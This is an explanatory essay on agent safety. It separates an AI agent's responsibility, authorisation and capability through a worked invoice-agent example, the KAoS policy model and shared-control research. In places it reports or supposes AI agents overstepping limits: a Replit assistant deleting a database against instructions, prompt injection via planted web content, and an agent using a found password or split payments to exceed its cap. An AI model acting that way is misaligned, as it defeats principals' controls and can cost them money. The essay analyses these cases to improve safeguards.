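# Agent autonomy as responsibility, authorisation and capability, and what each means for safety

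## What are an agent's responsibility, authorisation and capability?

An AI agent is a system, usually software with an AI model at its core, that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a task. Its autonomy has three parts: what someone has made it responsible for (responsibility), what it is allowed to do (authorisation) and what it is able to do (capability). People who deploy agents often treat capability as authorisation. For example, a hospital might let a robot work on its wards because the manufacturer has shown that it can deliver a meal tray. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint in which the company Wybe Labs proposes its own certification scheme for robots, calls this a category error. It argues that capability belongs to the system, while authorisation depends on the place, the people and the supervision around it.

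Suppose a small firm makes an agent responsible for paying suppliers' invoices when they fall due and for filing the firm's tax return. The firm authorises the agent to pay up to £5,000 at a time. The agent is capable of paying much more, because it uses the firm's online bank account and the bank would carry out a much larger payment from the same login.

### The terms

An agent differs from an ordinary program in how its behaviour comes about. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A standing order at the bank is a program in this sense, since someone fixed the amount and the date beforehand. The invoice agent has a goal and works out the steps itself, including steps for cases nobody foresaw, such as an invoice with two different due dates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*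 (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome comes back as input for the next step.

The principal is the person or organisation, here the firm, that the agent acts for and that assigns its tasks and permissions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that owning an agent is not enough to be its principal, because an owner who wrote the agent's goals at the start but kept no authority to revoke or override them has no mandate over its behaviour, even if the owner can still switch it off. The firm passes this test because it can take the tax return away from the agent at any time.

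Responsibility means the tasks and outcomes that the principal assigns to the agent in advance, here the due invoices and the tax return. In ordinary English the word also covers blame after the event, which is better called accountability. A software agent can have many responsibilities but no accountability. If the return is late, the tax office will pursue the firm, not the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that agents do not face the penalties, or respond to the career and reputational incentives, that help keep a trusted employee careful. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), when one person delegates a function to another, responsibility for carrying it out passes along with the power to do so, whereas delegation to a program is a one-sided act by the human.

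Authorisation is the set of actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, it might be authorised to pay a supplier £4,000 but not £6,000, however good the reason for the larger payment.

Intrinsic capability is what the agent can do with its own knowledge and skill, such as reading a scanned invoice, matching it to an order and composing a valid payment instruction. It doesn't include the bank login, because the firm lent that to the agent. Shajari uses a broader sense, which counts tools and credentials as part of an agent's technical capability. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) comes closer to the narrow sense by separating an agent's competencies, meaning its powers of reasoning, from its authority. The narrow sense is more useful for safety because it separates skills, which the firm cannot take back, from access such as a login, which the firm can revoke in a minute.

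Unacceptable behaviour is an act or omission that the principal or the people affected would reject. Suppose a fraudster emails a forged invoice for £4,800 and the agent pays it. The amount is under the limit and paying invoices is the agent's job, but the firm would reject the payment. So an action can be both authorised and unacceptable. A human bookkeeper might have paused over the unfamiliar sender, but Shajari notes that organisations cannot assume an agent will recognise the exceptional case and hold back.

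The definition does not depend on why the behaviour occurred. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts the harm that agents do under well-meaning operators by its source. The agent may misread its goal, the operator may have given it too broad a mandate, or outside content, such as a web page with planted instructions, may redirect it. Each source needs a different fix, although the firm loses money in all three cases.

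### Changing one part at a time

Suppose the firm also makes the agent responsible for reimbursing staff expenses. Only its responsibility has changed, because the limit is still £5,000 and the model is no more skilled. If nobody gives the agent access to the expenses system, it has a duty that it cannot carry out. Shajari states the general rule that an assigned role neither establishes authority nor widens it. A role also does not narrow what a system is able to do. A language model instructed to act as a research analyst is still able to write an order to a stockbroker.

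Next, the finance director hears about a fraud at another company and lowers the limit to £1,000. This reduces the agent's authorisation, but the agent is still responsible for the larger invoices and its skill hasn't changed. Shajari describes a trading case in which a violent market disruption undermines the evidence that justified an agent's authority. Shajari's proposed control system can then cut that authority from live trading to recommendations only, although the model, strategy, tools and credentials all stay the same. Eide and Holt apply the same idea by tying each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site. The same robot can then have different levels of permission in a warehouse and a care home, with an identical capability profile in both.

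Finally, the software's supplier replaces the agent's model with a stronger one. The agent now reads bad scans better and probably does many other things better too. Its duties and its £5,000 limit are unchanged, but the reason for the limit may no longer hold. Suppose the firm chose £5,000 after watching the old model for three months. Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. A test of an earlier version may be authentic and up to date, yet provide little information about the system now running. Shajari proposes reassessing the agent's authority after any change relevant to it. One independent researcher has tried this on a prototype with simulated trades. The trial is evidence that software can keep capability and authority separate, but not yet that doing so prevents harm.

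*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports Feng and colleagues' argument that a capability benchmark alone cannot measure autonomy, because designers can choose how much an agent involves its user regardless of how capable it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes how much freedom a system has from how reliably it uses that freedom. A system with broad permissions may perform poorly on long tasks, and a highly capable one may work under close supervision.

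A change in an agent's responsibility, authorisation or capability does not automatically produce matching changes in the other two, so someone has to make them. A sensible firm would still consider all three together when setting each one.

### Who sets each part

A principal, such as a firm, decides what an agent must do (its responsibility) and what it may do (its authorisation), but has to find out what the agent can do (its capability). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes delegation as assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job, and says the delegator must match the task to the recipient's abilities. It warns that a delegator may wrongly assume the recipient has an ability and give it a task of unsuitable difficulty.

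Permissions come from the principal or from whoever owns the system on which the agent acts. If the firm allows payments of up to £5,000 but the bank caps online payments from that account at £3,000, the agent may pay up to £3,000. In Shajari's model, the principal declares a ceiling on the agent's authority, which the policies of resource owners, regulators and others can narrow but never extend. Permissions can also expire automatically. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an agent whose owner, Alice, lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When that period ends, the agent loses its right to trade, but Alice remains the accountable owner.

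An agent's capability does not expire. It comes from training and design, which happen mostly outside the firm. Reid and colleagues attribute much of agents' recent skill to targeted training inside the companies that make the models, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks whose results a program can check. The firm acquired that skill with the product, along with many other skills it never asked for. For example, a model that can read invoices can usually also write convincing ones.

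For this reason, a decision alone cannot withdraw a capability. The finance director can end a permission with an email, but the model will still be able to compose a payment instruction for £50,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The instructions changed what the assistant was allowed to do, but it was still able to delete the database.

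The firm can also replace the model with a weaker one or ask the developer to retrain it, but both are slow and imprecise. More often it will take back access it granted, such as the bank login. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that restricting a system's access may reduce the consequences of a failure without any change to the underlying model. They add that how well this works depends on which channels stay open and on whether people or connected systems offer another route. For example, the agent can still move money if a clerk pays whatever it recommends.

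### How likely and how large

Anyone judging the danger of an agent needs to know how likely it is to behave unacceptably and how much harm it does when that happens. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measure the two separately. They ran 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk, where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and had a language model check each run for breaches of set rules. One score is the share of tasks without any breach. The other looks only at the tasks with a breach and averages their severity, with a weight of 0.25 for a low-severity breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The safety score combines them:

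safety = 1 − (probability of a breach × average severity of a breach)

The most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most breaches were low or moderate in severity. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for an agent that pays invoices. The results come from 26 tasks and an automated judge that makes errors, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

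A product of this kind can hide how severe an agent's breaches are. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 12% of tasks scores 0.97, because 0.12 × 0.25 is 0.03. An agent that commits a high-severity breach in 3% of tasks gets the same score, though few firms would be indifferent between the two. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

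Responsibility, authorisation and capability mainly affect the size of the harm. Whether the agent pays the forged invoice depends on how good the forgery is and how well the model spots forgeries. How much the firm then loses depends on the limit per payment, how many payments the agent may make before anyone looks, and whether the payments can be reversed. Tomašev and colleagues emphasise reversibility, and ask for stricter safeguards around a financial trade or a deleted database than around a draft email. The firm can learn most of these things in advance from its own settings. But it can only use trials to estimate how likely the agent is to fall for a forgery, and the forgeries a fraudster sends will differ from those in the trials.

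The claim holds only for the most part. Capability also affects likelihood, as the falling breach rates of newer models suggest, and a vague duty invites bad behaviour. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives "resolve all complaints" as an example of a mandate that is too broad. A better model may also err less often but do more damage when it errs. Eide and Holt assert the second part of this, that a more capable system can cause more harm without proper authorisation. However, their illustrations compare robots under different degrees of supervision, from one with a human operator at the controls to one that could do harm at scale before anyone intervened, so they support a point about oversight better than one about capability.

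### Harm by doing and harm by failing to do

Paying the forged invoice is harm by commission, meaning harm from what the agent does. If the agent never files the tax return and the firm incurs a penalty, that is harm by omission, because the agent failed to do something others relied on it to do. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, puts "failing to act when necessary" in the same category of failure as skipping, reordering or wrongly performing steps.

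Safety tests tend to check for wrong actions rather than failures to act. The four rules that Rabanser and colleagues checked on the customer-service desk concern unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and attempts to get round policy. If an agent left a customer's legitimate request unanswered, that would count as a failed task in the accuracy figures but would not breach any of those rules.

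An agent can cause harm by failing to act only if it has been made responsible for a task, but harmful actions don't require any assigned responsibility. For example, an agent with no duties can still send money to the wrong account if it has the login, but it can't fail to file a tax return that nobody assigned to it. Failing to act causes harm because other people rely on the agent to do the task. A firm's bookkeeper might stop preparing the tax return once the agent takes it over, so nobody else would be preparing it if the agent didn't.

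Tighter permissions limit the harm an agent can do by acting, but they don't prevent harm from its failures to act. Lowering the payment limit from £5,000 to £1,000 caps the loss from any single forged invoice, but doesn't make the agent more likely to file the tax return. It may also add to the omissions, since a genuine invoice for £3,000 will now go unpaid until somebody notices.

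## How has agent research formalised the three parts?

The division into responsibility, authorisation and capability doesn't seem to come from any single paper. Several works make much the same division under other names, and the fullest early version comes from a group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. The group was building software to keep agents and robots within limits that people could change while the agents were running. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes what an actor can do (capability), what it may do (authorisation) and what it must do (responsibility), each as a set of actions. An actor can be a person, an animal, a program or anything else that acts.

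The three-part division draws partly on older work in agent theory and network administration. Jung and colleagues roughly compare it to three aspects of autonomy that Falcone and Castelfranchi described in 2002. Environmental autonomy depends on how many actions an agent's surroundings leave open to it. Self-sufficiency, which Falcone and Castelfranchi treat as part of social autonomy, depends on how much the agent can achieve without others. Deontic autonomy consists of the permissions and obligations that govern the agent's choices. On these, Jung and colleagues also cite Ponder, a language that researchers at Imperial College published in 2000 for writing security and management rules for distributed computer systems, such as who may open which file.

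Newer work often divides autonomy in two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), for instance, separates autonomy from capability and suggests evaluations in which a user and the agent work on tasks together. Tomašev and colleagues' account of delegation has all three parts, which they call responsibility, authority and ability. Shajari calls them role, authority and capability.

This variety makes studies hard to compare, because "autonomy" may mean an agent's permissions, its skill or both. *Kaa* (2005), a follow-up paper from the Florida group, reported a general lack of consensus on terminology and basic concepts.

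### The sets of actions

Jung and colleagues start from two meanings of "autonomous". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and the other is self-directedness, freedom from other people's control. A teenager with a good income and a strict curfew has plenty of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness. In their model, self-sufficiency becomes the descriptive dimension, which covers the actions an actor is capable of performing in a given context. Self-directedness becomes the prescriptive dimension, which covers the actions the actor is allowed or required to perform.

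The largest set contains the potential actions, which are all the actions, by any actor, that the system's ontology defines. An ontology here is the vocabulary a program uses to represent its world, so the program cannot represent an action that the ontology leaves out. The designers need to include only actions that matter for some rule.

Possible actions are those that some actor could conceivably achieve in the current context. Performable actions are the possible actions that a particular actor is capable of. Capability here combines an actor's ability, or intrinsic capability, with its resources. Resources are all the other assets the actor can currently draw on, such as the invoice agent's bank login.

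On the prescriptive side, an action is permitted if the rules allow the actor to take it, and obligated if the rules require it. An action that is both possible and permitted is available. An available action is achievable if the actor can perform it on its own.

Jung and colleagues give these definitions in words and a diagram of overlapping rectangles, but they translate easily into set notation. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "the actions found in both":

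performable ⊆ possible ⊆ potential

available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable = performable ∩ permitted

The last line can drop "possible" because every performable action is already possible. Obligated actions need their own set because the definitions don't guarantee that an actor can do what the rules require of it, or even that it is permitted to.

Some actions are only jointly achievable, meaning that actors can do them together but not alone. Rules can also create joint obligations. For example, if a bank requires two signatures on a large transfer, the transfer is a joint action, however capable each signatory is.

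The model has two dimensions rather than the three parts used here, because it groups permissions and obligations together as external rules. Separating them is useful for safety because harm by omission, unlike harm by commission, presupposes a duty to act.

### The invoice agent in ten actions

Suppose the ontology for the firm's accounts contains ten actions. The firm's bank has stopped issuing cheque books, so nobody can sign a paper cheque. The agent has logins for the bank, the accounting software, the email system and the tax office, but no telephone line. The firm has said the agent may telephone suppliers to negotiate, because the finance director expected to buy a voice service and then didn't.

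| Action | Possible | Performable | Permitted | Achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Match it to an order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay up to £5,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay more than £5,000 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Change a supplier's bank details | yes | yes | no | no |
| Delete the ledger | yes | yes | no | no |
| Email a supplier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
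| File the tax return | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Negotiate by phone | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sign a paper cheque | no | no | no | no |

Nine actions are possible, eight are performable and six are permitted. All six permitted actions are also possible, so they are available. Only five of these are achievable, because the agent has no way to make a phone call.

"Achievable" is a slightly misleading word for this set. The agent has the skill and the login to delete the ledger, but deletion counts as unachievable in the model because it is against the rules. The other two actions that are possible but forbidden are paying more than £5,000 and changing a supplier's bank details. The agent could take any of these three actions if it ignored or misunderstood its instructions, so anyone assessing its safety should list them separately from the achievable ones.

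The sets also show the difference between a rule and a barrier. If the finance director forbids payments above £5,000, those payments leave the permitted set but stay in the performable set. If the bank also rejects them from the agent's login, this enforcement removes them from the performable set too, and the firm no longer depends on the agent's obedience.

Negotiating by phone is the opposite case, because the agent has permission to do it but lacks the means. The permission does no harm for now, but if somebody later connects a voice service, the agent will immediately be able to phone suppliers without anyone having reconsidered whether it should. Until then, the call is a jointly achievable action, since the agent can prepare the figures and a clerk can phone the supplier.

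On an ordinary day the agent has two obligated actions, paying invoices and filing the tax return when they are due. Jung and colleagues note that an obligation commits some of an actor's resources and so reduces its overall capability. Suppose the account holds £20,000 and invoices for £18,000 fall due on Friday. The agent can pay another supplier £4,000 on Thursday, but then it can't meet Friday's obligations. Setting aside the £18,000 leaves only £2,000 for anything else, even though nobody has changed the payment limit or the login.

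Both dimensions have an upper limit. An actor has absolute freedom if it may do everything that is possible and has no obligations. It has absolute capability if it can perform everything that is possible, and absolute autonomy if it has both. With absolute freedom, the invoice agent could achieve eight of the ten actions, since it would still have no phone. With absolute capability and its present permissions, it could achieve six. With absolute autonomy, it could achieve nine, all except the cheque, which is impossible for any actor.

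Absolute autonomy in this sense is relative to a situation, and may be quite modest. A thermostat would have it in a world where the only possible actions were to turn the heating on and off, as long as nobody told it when to do either. In a later article, Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues argue that autonomy results from an interaction between the system, the task and the situation, rather than being a property of the system. They point out that no person or machine can act autonomously in every task and situation, but even the simplest machine can do so if the task and context are narrow enough. The table supports this, because the same agent at another firm, with a read-only login and a telephone line, would have different entries in several rows.

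### Four kinds of policy

The Florida group built the prescriptive dimension into a working system, KAoS, which stores and enforces rules, called policies, for agents, robots and other software. A KAoS policy only constrains an actor's behaviour, and the actor is free to do as it likes within those limits, whereas in much of robotics and machine learning a policy specifies the action to take in each state.

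Jung and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- A positive authorisation permits an action. The agent may pay invoices of up to £5,000.
- A negative authorisation forbids one. The agent may not change a supplier's bank details.
- A positive obligation requires an action. The agent must file the tax return before the deadline.
- A negative obligation waives a requirement. The agent need not pay an invoice that the firm is disputing.

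A negative obligation removes a duty without forbidding the action, so it is easy to confuse with a ban. If the firm waives the duty to pay a disputed invoice, the agent may still pay it. To stop the payment, the firm also needs a negative authorisation. A firm that tells its agent "don't worry about the Harris invoice for now" may mean that the agent need not pay the invoice or that it must not, and a human bookkeeper would probably ask which.

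Each policy names the class of actions it controls, the actors it applies to, and details such as its priority and where the system enforces it. A policy may apply only under certain conditions. An obligation also has a trigger, an event that brings the duty into force. For instance, the arrival of an invoice could oblige the agent to record it in the ledger. Administrators can attach a rationale to a policy and a penalty for violating it. Authorities can impose policies on an actor against its will, and actors can also bind themselves by agreement.

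Jung and colleagues wanted to change an agent's limits without rewriting its code or needing its cooperation. Not needing its cooperation matters more for safety, because an agent that has misread its task will not reliably keep to a rule if compliance depends on its own judgement. Something other than the agent therefore has to enforce the rule, such as the software that passes its payment instructions to the bank.

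KAoS stored its policies in OWL, a formal language for describing concepts and their relations, and used an automatic theorem prover to work out which policies applied to an action. A policy about "suppliers" would therefore also cover "overseas suppliers" if the ontology defined them as a subclass. The core ontology had more than 100 classes and 60 properties. On a desktop processor of the time, adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds and a query took a few milliseconds.

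Users and agents could both ask KAoS whether an action was permitted and which duties would follow from it. If an action broke a policy, KAoS could suggest changes that would make it comply, such as removing a recipient from a message or stripping out sensitive information. This helps an agent that is trying to obey the rules, but an agent under a fraudster's influence could use the same feature to look for a version of the payment that the rules allow.

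#### When policies conflict

Policies written at different times often contradict one another. KAoS checked for three kinds of contradiction: a permission against a prohibition, a requirement against a waiver, and a requirement against a prohibition. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an actor may communicate with everyone in a group, until a new policy forbids it from communicating with one member.

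The invoice agent is required to pay suppliers' invoices when they fall due and prohibited from paying more than £5,000, so the two policies conflict when a £7,000 invoice falls due. KAoS could detect this conflict as soon as somebody entered the second policy, before any such invoice existed. To decide which policy took precedence, it compared their numerical priorities and the times they were last updated, favouring the higher number and the later update. If that didn't resolve the conflict, it prompted the administrator to choose.

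The administrator could delete one of the policies or change its priority. They could also have KAoS "harmonise" the pair by rewriting one policy so that the two no longer overlap. Here the duty might become "pay invoices of up to £5,000 when they fall due". A further option, still in development in 2004, would have split a policy in two, so that the overlapping part could have its own priority.

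Harmonising makes the rules consistent by removing the agent's duty to make a payment it was forbidden to make. But the supplier is still owed £7,000, and nobody has a duty to pay it unless the firm gives that duty to a person. A check for contradictions cannot detect this gap, because two policies that leave a task to nobody do not contradict each other.

### Four ways to adjust an agent's autonomy

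The model was meant for "adjustable autonomy", in which people or software widen or narrow an agent's freedom as conditions change. Jung and colleagues list four ways to enlarge the set of achievable actions when it is too small: removing constraints in the environment, granting the agent more permissions, supplying outside help so that it can do more jointly with others, and relieving it of some obligations to free resources for other tasks.

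A hospital robot that should take a meal to a second-floor ward may be stuck on the ground floor for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which set is too small. If the lift is broken, the hospital has to repair it, which changes what is possible. If the lift works but the rules reserve it for patients, the manager can give the robot permission to use it. If the robot may use the lift but can't press the button, a porter can press it, and this help adds to the robot's capability. If the robot's battery is too low because it spent the morning carrying linen, the hospital can remove the linen round from the robot's obligations.

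The same diagnosis applies to the invoice agent. To pay an outstanding bill of £7,000, the agent needs permission or a person who can approve the payment. If the tax office accepts a form only on paper, the agent cannot submit it unless the tax office makes that possible. A more capable model would help with neither problem.

All four adjustments can also be reversed, which is usually what a firm wants after something has gone wrong. It can withdraw a permission, take back a login, or close off a possibility for everyone, for example by asking the bank to disable international transfers on the account. The fourth reversal, adding obligations, is a poor way to make an agent safe. In the model, more duties leave an actor with fewer spare resources, so a busy robot has less time to misbehave, but this does little to restrain software that can work on many tasks at once. Each new duty is also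 another thing the agent can fail to do.

Jung and colleagues argue that more autonomy is not always better. They compare an unsophisticated agent with too much freedom to a child left alone in city streets at rush hour, and say that a capable agent under too many constraints will never realise its potential. They look for a "sweet spot" between convenience, which favours delegating everything, and comfort, which favours holding back whatever the agent can't be trusted to do well. They also doubt that autonomy can be measured on a single scale, because it has several dimensions. If a firm doubles its agent's payment limit but takes away its email account, it is not obvious whether the agent has become more autonomous.

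Giving an agent more options also requires more computation, since the agent has more actions to consider. Jung and colleagues see reducing this computation as another use for policies. A policy lets someone else rule out or require an action before the agent spends any effort on deciding.

### Limits of the model

The sets contain single actions, but harm often comes from a combination. Suppose the agent settles the £7,000 invoice with two payments of £3,500. Each payment is performable and permitted, and therefore achievable, yet together they get around the limit. KAoS partly addressed this by allowing the description of an action to include the time and the previous history. The firm could then forbid the agent to pay any one supplier more than £5,000 in a week, but somebody would have to think of the dangerous combination in advance. The group was also investigating a function that would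 explore the consequences of an action, and their consequences in turn, to a chosen depth. It would find a dangerous combination only if the search went deep enough.

Prohibitions can also have unwanted effects when combined. Jung and colleagues describe one policy that stops the actors in a domain from communicating with each other and another that stops them from communicating with anyone outside it. The two policies do not conflict, but together they stop every actor in the domain from communicating at all. In 2004, KAoS did not yet warn administrators about such cases.

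The model also assumes that the list of actions is known. This was reasonable for the software of the time, because each component had a fixed set of functions. To write a KAoS policy, an administrator chose an actor and then picked from a menu of actions that actors of that type could perform. Nobody can write a complete menu for an agent built on a language model. The invoice agent might open an account with a second payment company in the firm's name, or email a clerk and persuade them to make a payment that the agent isn't allowed to make. Neither action is among the ten in the table. The model defines a possible action as one that somebody deems "sufficiently imaginable", so the set leaves out any action that the person drawing it up didn't imagine.

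How serious this is depends on whether the firm blocks or allows actions that no policy mentions. If it permits five actions and blocks everything else, it stops the second payment account along with every other action nobody foresaw. If it lists only what is forbidden, every unforeseen action gets through. Blocking by default is safer, but it works only if the software can identify each action correctly. An email that persuades a clerk to make a payment looks much like any other email to a colleague, and permission to "email a supplier" covers both a polite reminder and a promise to pay double.

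An action is either in a set or not, but a real agent may succeed at it only some of the time. The table counts "match it to an order" as performable, though the agent may get one match in fifty wrong. Jung and colleagues do write of actions that are "likely" to be achievable, and of actions that someone "judges" or "deems" the actor capable of. So the sets reflect somebody's estimate of what the agent can do, and that estimate can be too high or too low. If the firm underestimates the agent, the agent will be able to perform more forbidden actions than the firm's table shows.

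Obligations in KAoS attach to actions, but principals often assign outcomes. Software can check whether an agent has filed a tax return, but no list of required actions fully captures "keep our suppliers happy". An agent could meet every obligation the firm wrote for that purpose and still lose a supplier. Limiting obligations to actions does, however, let a machine enforce them. The KAoS group defended specifying constraints rather than detailed plans by quoting the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who noted that regulators in aviation and nuclear power set very specific constraints but let companies choose how to comply. Sheridan also reported an argument by Vicente and Pejtersen that a navigator with a map copes better with surprises than one with a sequence of directions.

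Finally, the model defined policies precisely enough for a theorem prover to reason about them, but described capability mostly in prose and a diagram. KAoS could compare one policy with another, but only later versions were meant to handle a duty that was impossible because the actor's resources were already committed. Jung and colleagues wrote that they hoped to complete a formal model "over the next several months" that would combine reasoning over the ontology with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. This formal model would have described how a system can decide when an agent's autonomy needs adjusting, and might also have dealt with actions that succeed only some of the time.

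A year later, *Kaa* introduced an extension of KAoS for adjusting autonomy through policies, and gave examples of how changes along the various dimensions might improve the performance of teams of people and agents. It is unclear whether the group ever published the complete formal model. The definitions of the sets and the table of ten actions don't depend on it, but without the complete version, the model doesn't provide a method for deciding how far to widen or narrow an agent's permissions when its capability is uncertain.

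## How should responsibility, authority and ability match one another?

The sets of performable, permitted and obligated actions leave open how far each set should extend compared with the others. Research on automated cars offers a simple rule for this. A German group around Frank Flemisch, who studies how people and machines share control, worked it out in 2012, and Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, later applied it to systems built on AI. An actor's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability:

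responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

### What the rule compares

The group relates all three terms to control. An actor controls a situation if it has enough influence to make or keep the situation the way it wants. This usually takes a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting. A driver who looks down at a phone breaks this loop because they stop perceiving the road, even if they still hold the wheel.

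Ability is the skill and means to perceive, choose adequately and act. It includes resources such as time and tools, so the invoice agent's bank login is part of its ability, just as it is part of capability in Jung and colleagues' model. But ability is stricter than their "performable", because it also requires the agent to choose its actions well. An agent that can send a payment but can't tell a genuine invoice from a forged one has only part of the ability to pay invoices.

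Authority here means authorisation, and responsibility includes both duties and accountability. The group also distinguishes the responsibility an actor feels from the responsibility others assign to it. A clerk who believes that the agent checks suppliers' bank details may feel no responsibility for checking them but still be blamed when a payment goes to the wrong account.

Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives the actor a reason to exercise it. The group considers it unfair to make an actor responsible for something it has no authority or ability to do, and unwise to give an actor authority it isn't able to use.

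The group writes of "portions" of control, which suggests comparing amounts, but amounts can mislead. In the table of ten actions, the invoice agent has six permitted actions and eight performable ones, so its authority looks smaller than its ability. Yet one of the six, negotiating by phone, is not among the eight. The rule works better as a statement about sets:

responsibilities ⊆ permissions ⊆ abilities

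On this reading, the firm breaks the rule twice. The agent has permission to use the phone but isn't able to, and a £7,000 invoice gives it a duty that exceeds its £5,000 limit.

The group also notices the opposite tendency, in which people who think highly of their own abilities want authority to match. Something similar happens with agents when a firm sees its agent handle small invoices well and raises the limit for that reason alone. The rule allows the firm to raise the limit but doesn't require it.

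### The double bind

The group based its rule on the "double bind" between responsibility and authority, an idea it credits to Woods and Cook (2002), in *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error*, and Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*. People in this bind are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think it requires.

In 1993, Hirschhorn described a US nuclear power plant whose managers told staff to follow written procedures to the letter. The nuclear regulator had encouraged plants to write detailed procedures after the accident at Three Mile Island, but this plant's procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers who followed a bad procedure might do the job badly, those who departed from it broke the policy, and those who waited for formal permission held up production. Licensed staff could also be fined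 personally for errors. Workers coped by developing a covert system of work, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

Machines can create the same bind. With many early expert systems, which were programs for diagnosing faults, the operator entered data and the program worked out the answer. The operator remained responsible for the diagnosis, but the program controlled the process of reaching it. Anyone looking back could blame the operator for ignoring good advice or for following bad advice. Such blame is easy to construct because, as Dekker points out, investigators who know how an accident ended can nearly always find written guidance that the people involved didn't follow.

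People face a related bind when procedures no longer fit the situation. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a passenger aircraft that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. When smoke reached the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested descending fast and dumping fuel early. The captain insisted on working through the checklists and put off the decision about fuel. In such a case, a crew can be blamed for rigidity if it sticks to the procedure, or for breaking the rules if it improvises and fails.

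Flemisch and colleagues argue that people can be accountable only if they have enough ability, autonomy and authority to control the situation. They include ability because someone may have full authority over a machine and still be unable to control it. They say this condition is violated in what Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for a machine they couldn't really control. A clerk who has to approve 600 of an agent's payments in one morning is in this position, because she may reject any of them but has no time to check them.

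### Who may change the division of control

The group distinguishes two levels of authority. Control authority is the authority to carry out a certain share of the control, and change authority is the authority to change how control is shared.

Its diagrams show both on a horizontal scale, from the driver doing everything to the machine doing everything. A bar above the scale marks the divisions of control that the driver can handle, and a bar below marks those the machine can handle. Smaller boxes show the divisions the designers allow, with a solid outline around the one in use and dashed outlines around the others. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means the actor may shift the division in that direction, and a dashed arrow means it may only propose a shift. C marks where control is supposed to lie, and R marks how the driver and the people behind the machine share responsibility.

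The group applied the diagrams to HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars with three modes: assisted, semi-automated and highly automated. In normal driving, the ability bars for the driver and the machine both cover the whole scale. The driver may switch between modes (solid arrows), while the machine may only suggest a switch (dashed arrows).

In an emergency, the driver's ability bar shrinks because no human could react in time. The machine gains a solid arrow, moves the C to full automation and takes over. The driver keeps the authority to take control back despite this loss of ability. The group admits that this breaks its own rule, and says it accepted the inconsistency because the law required that drivers could always override the machine.

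For the invoice agent, the £5,000 limit is control authority, and the power to raise the limit is change authority. A sensible firm would give the agent a dashed arrow, so that it could ask the finance director for a higher limit but not set one. However, the arrows show only who is allowed to change the division. If the bank lets anyone with the agent's login edit the payment limit, the agent is able to raise its own limit without the authority to do so.

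### Duties that exceed permissions

Suppose the £7,000 invoice falls due on Friday, and the firm has told the agent to pay every supplier on time. If the agent keeps to its limit, the supplier goes unpaid and may stop deliveries. To pay on time, the agent has to exceed the limit, perhaps by using a director's password it finds in an old email. A more capable model would probably find more ways to do so.

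Unlike the nuclear workers, the agent faces no fines. The pressure on it comes from the task, because when no permitted step reaches the goal, only forbidden ones are left. If the agent takes one and succeeds, the firm sees a satisfied supplier and has no reason to review the limit. Dekker describes the same effect in aircraft maintenance, where mechanics improvise when they lack tools or time, and supervisors take the safe results as proof that everyone is following the procedures.

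The agent could also report the problem and ask for help. This works only if somebody answers before Friday. The nuclear plant's staff had a channel for requesting changes to procedures, but it was too slow to be much use. The handover can also fail. If the agent emails the clerk and crosses the invoice off its list, while the clerk assumes the agent will pay, nobody pays. Flemisch's group calls this a control deficit.

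HAVEit guarded against such deficits with "interlocked" transitions. The car gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. If the driver didn't respond in time, the car stopped safely. The invoice agent could likewise keep the £7,000 invoice on its list and keep reminding the clerk until she confirmed she had taken it on.

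Stricter instructions don't remove the mismatch. Dekker argues that pressure to comply makes people demand more evidence before they adapt, so they more often fail to adapt when they should. If the firm insists more firmly that the agent must never exceed £5,000, more large invoices may go unpaid. With more leeway, people who lack the skill to adapt will make more adaptations that fail. If the firm tells the agent to use its judgement about the limit, it is relying on judgement it may never have tested.

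The firm can raise the agent's limit instead of narrowing its duty and leaving larger invoices to a person. This saves staff time, but is sensible only if the agent handles large invoices competently. Otherwise the firm has fixed the mismatch between duty and permission by permitting the agent to do work it can't do well.

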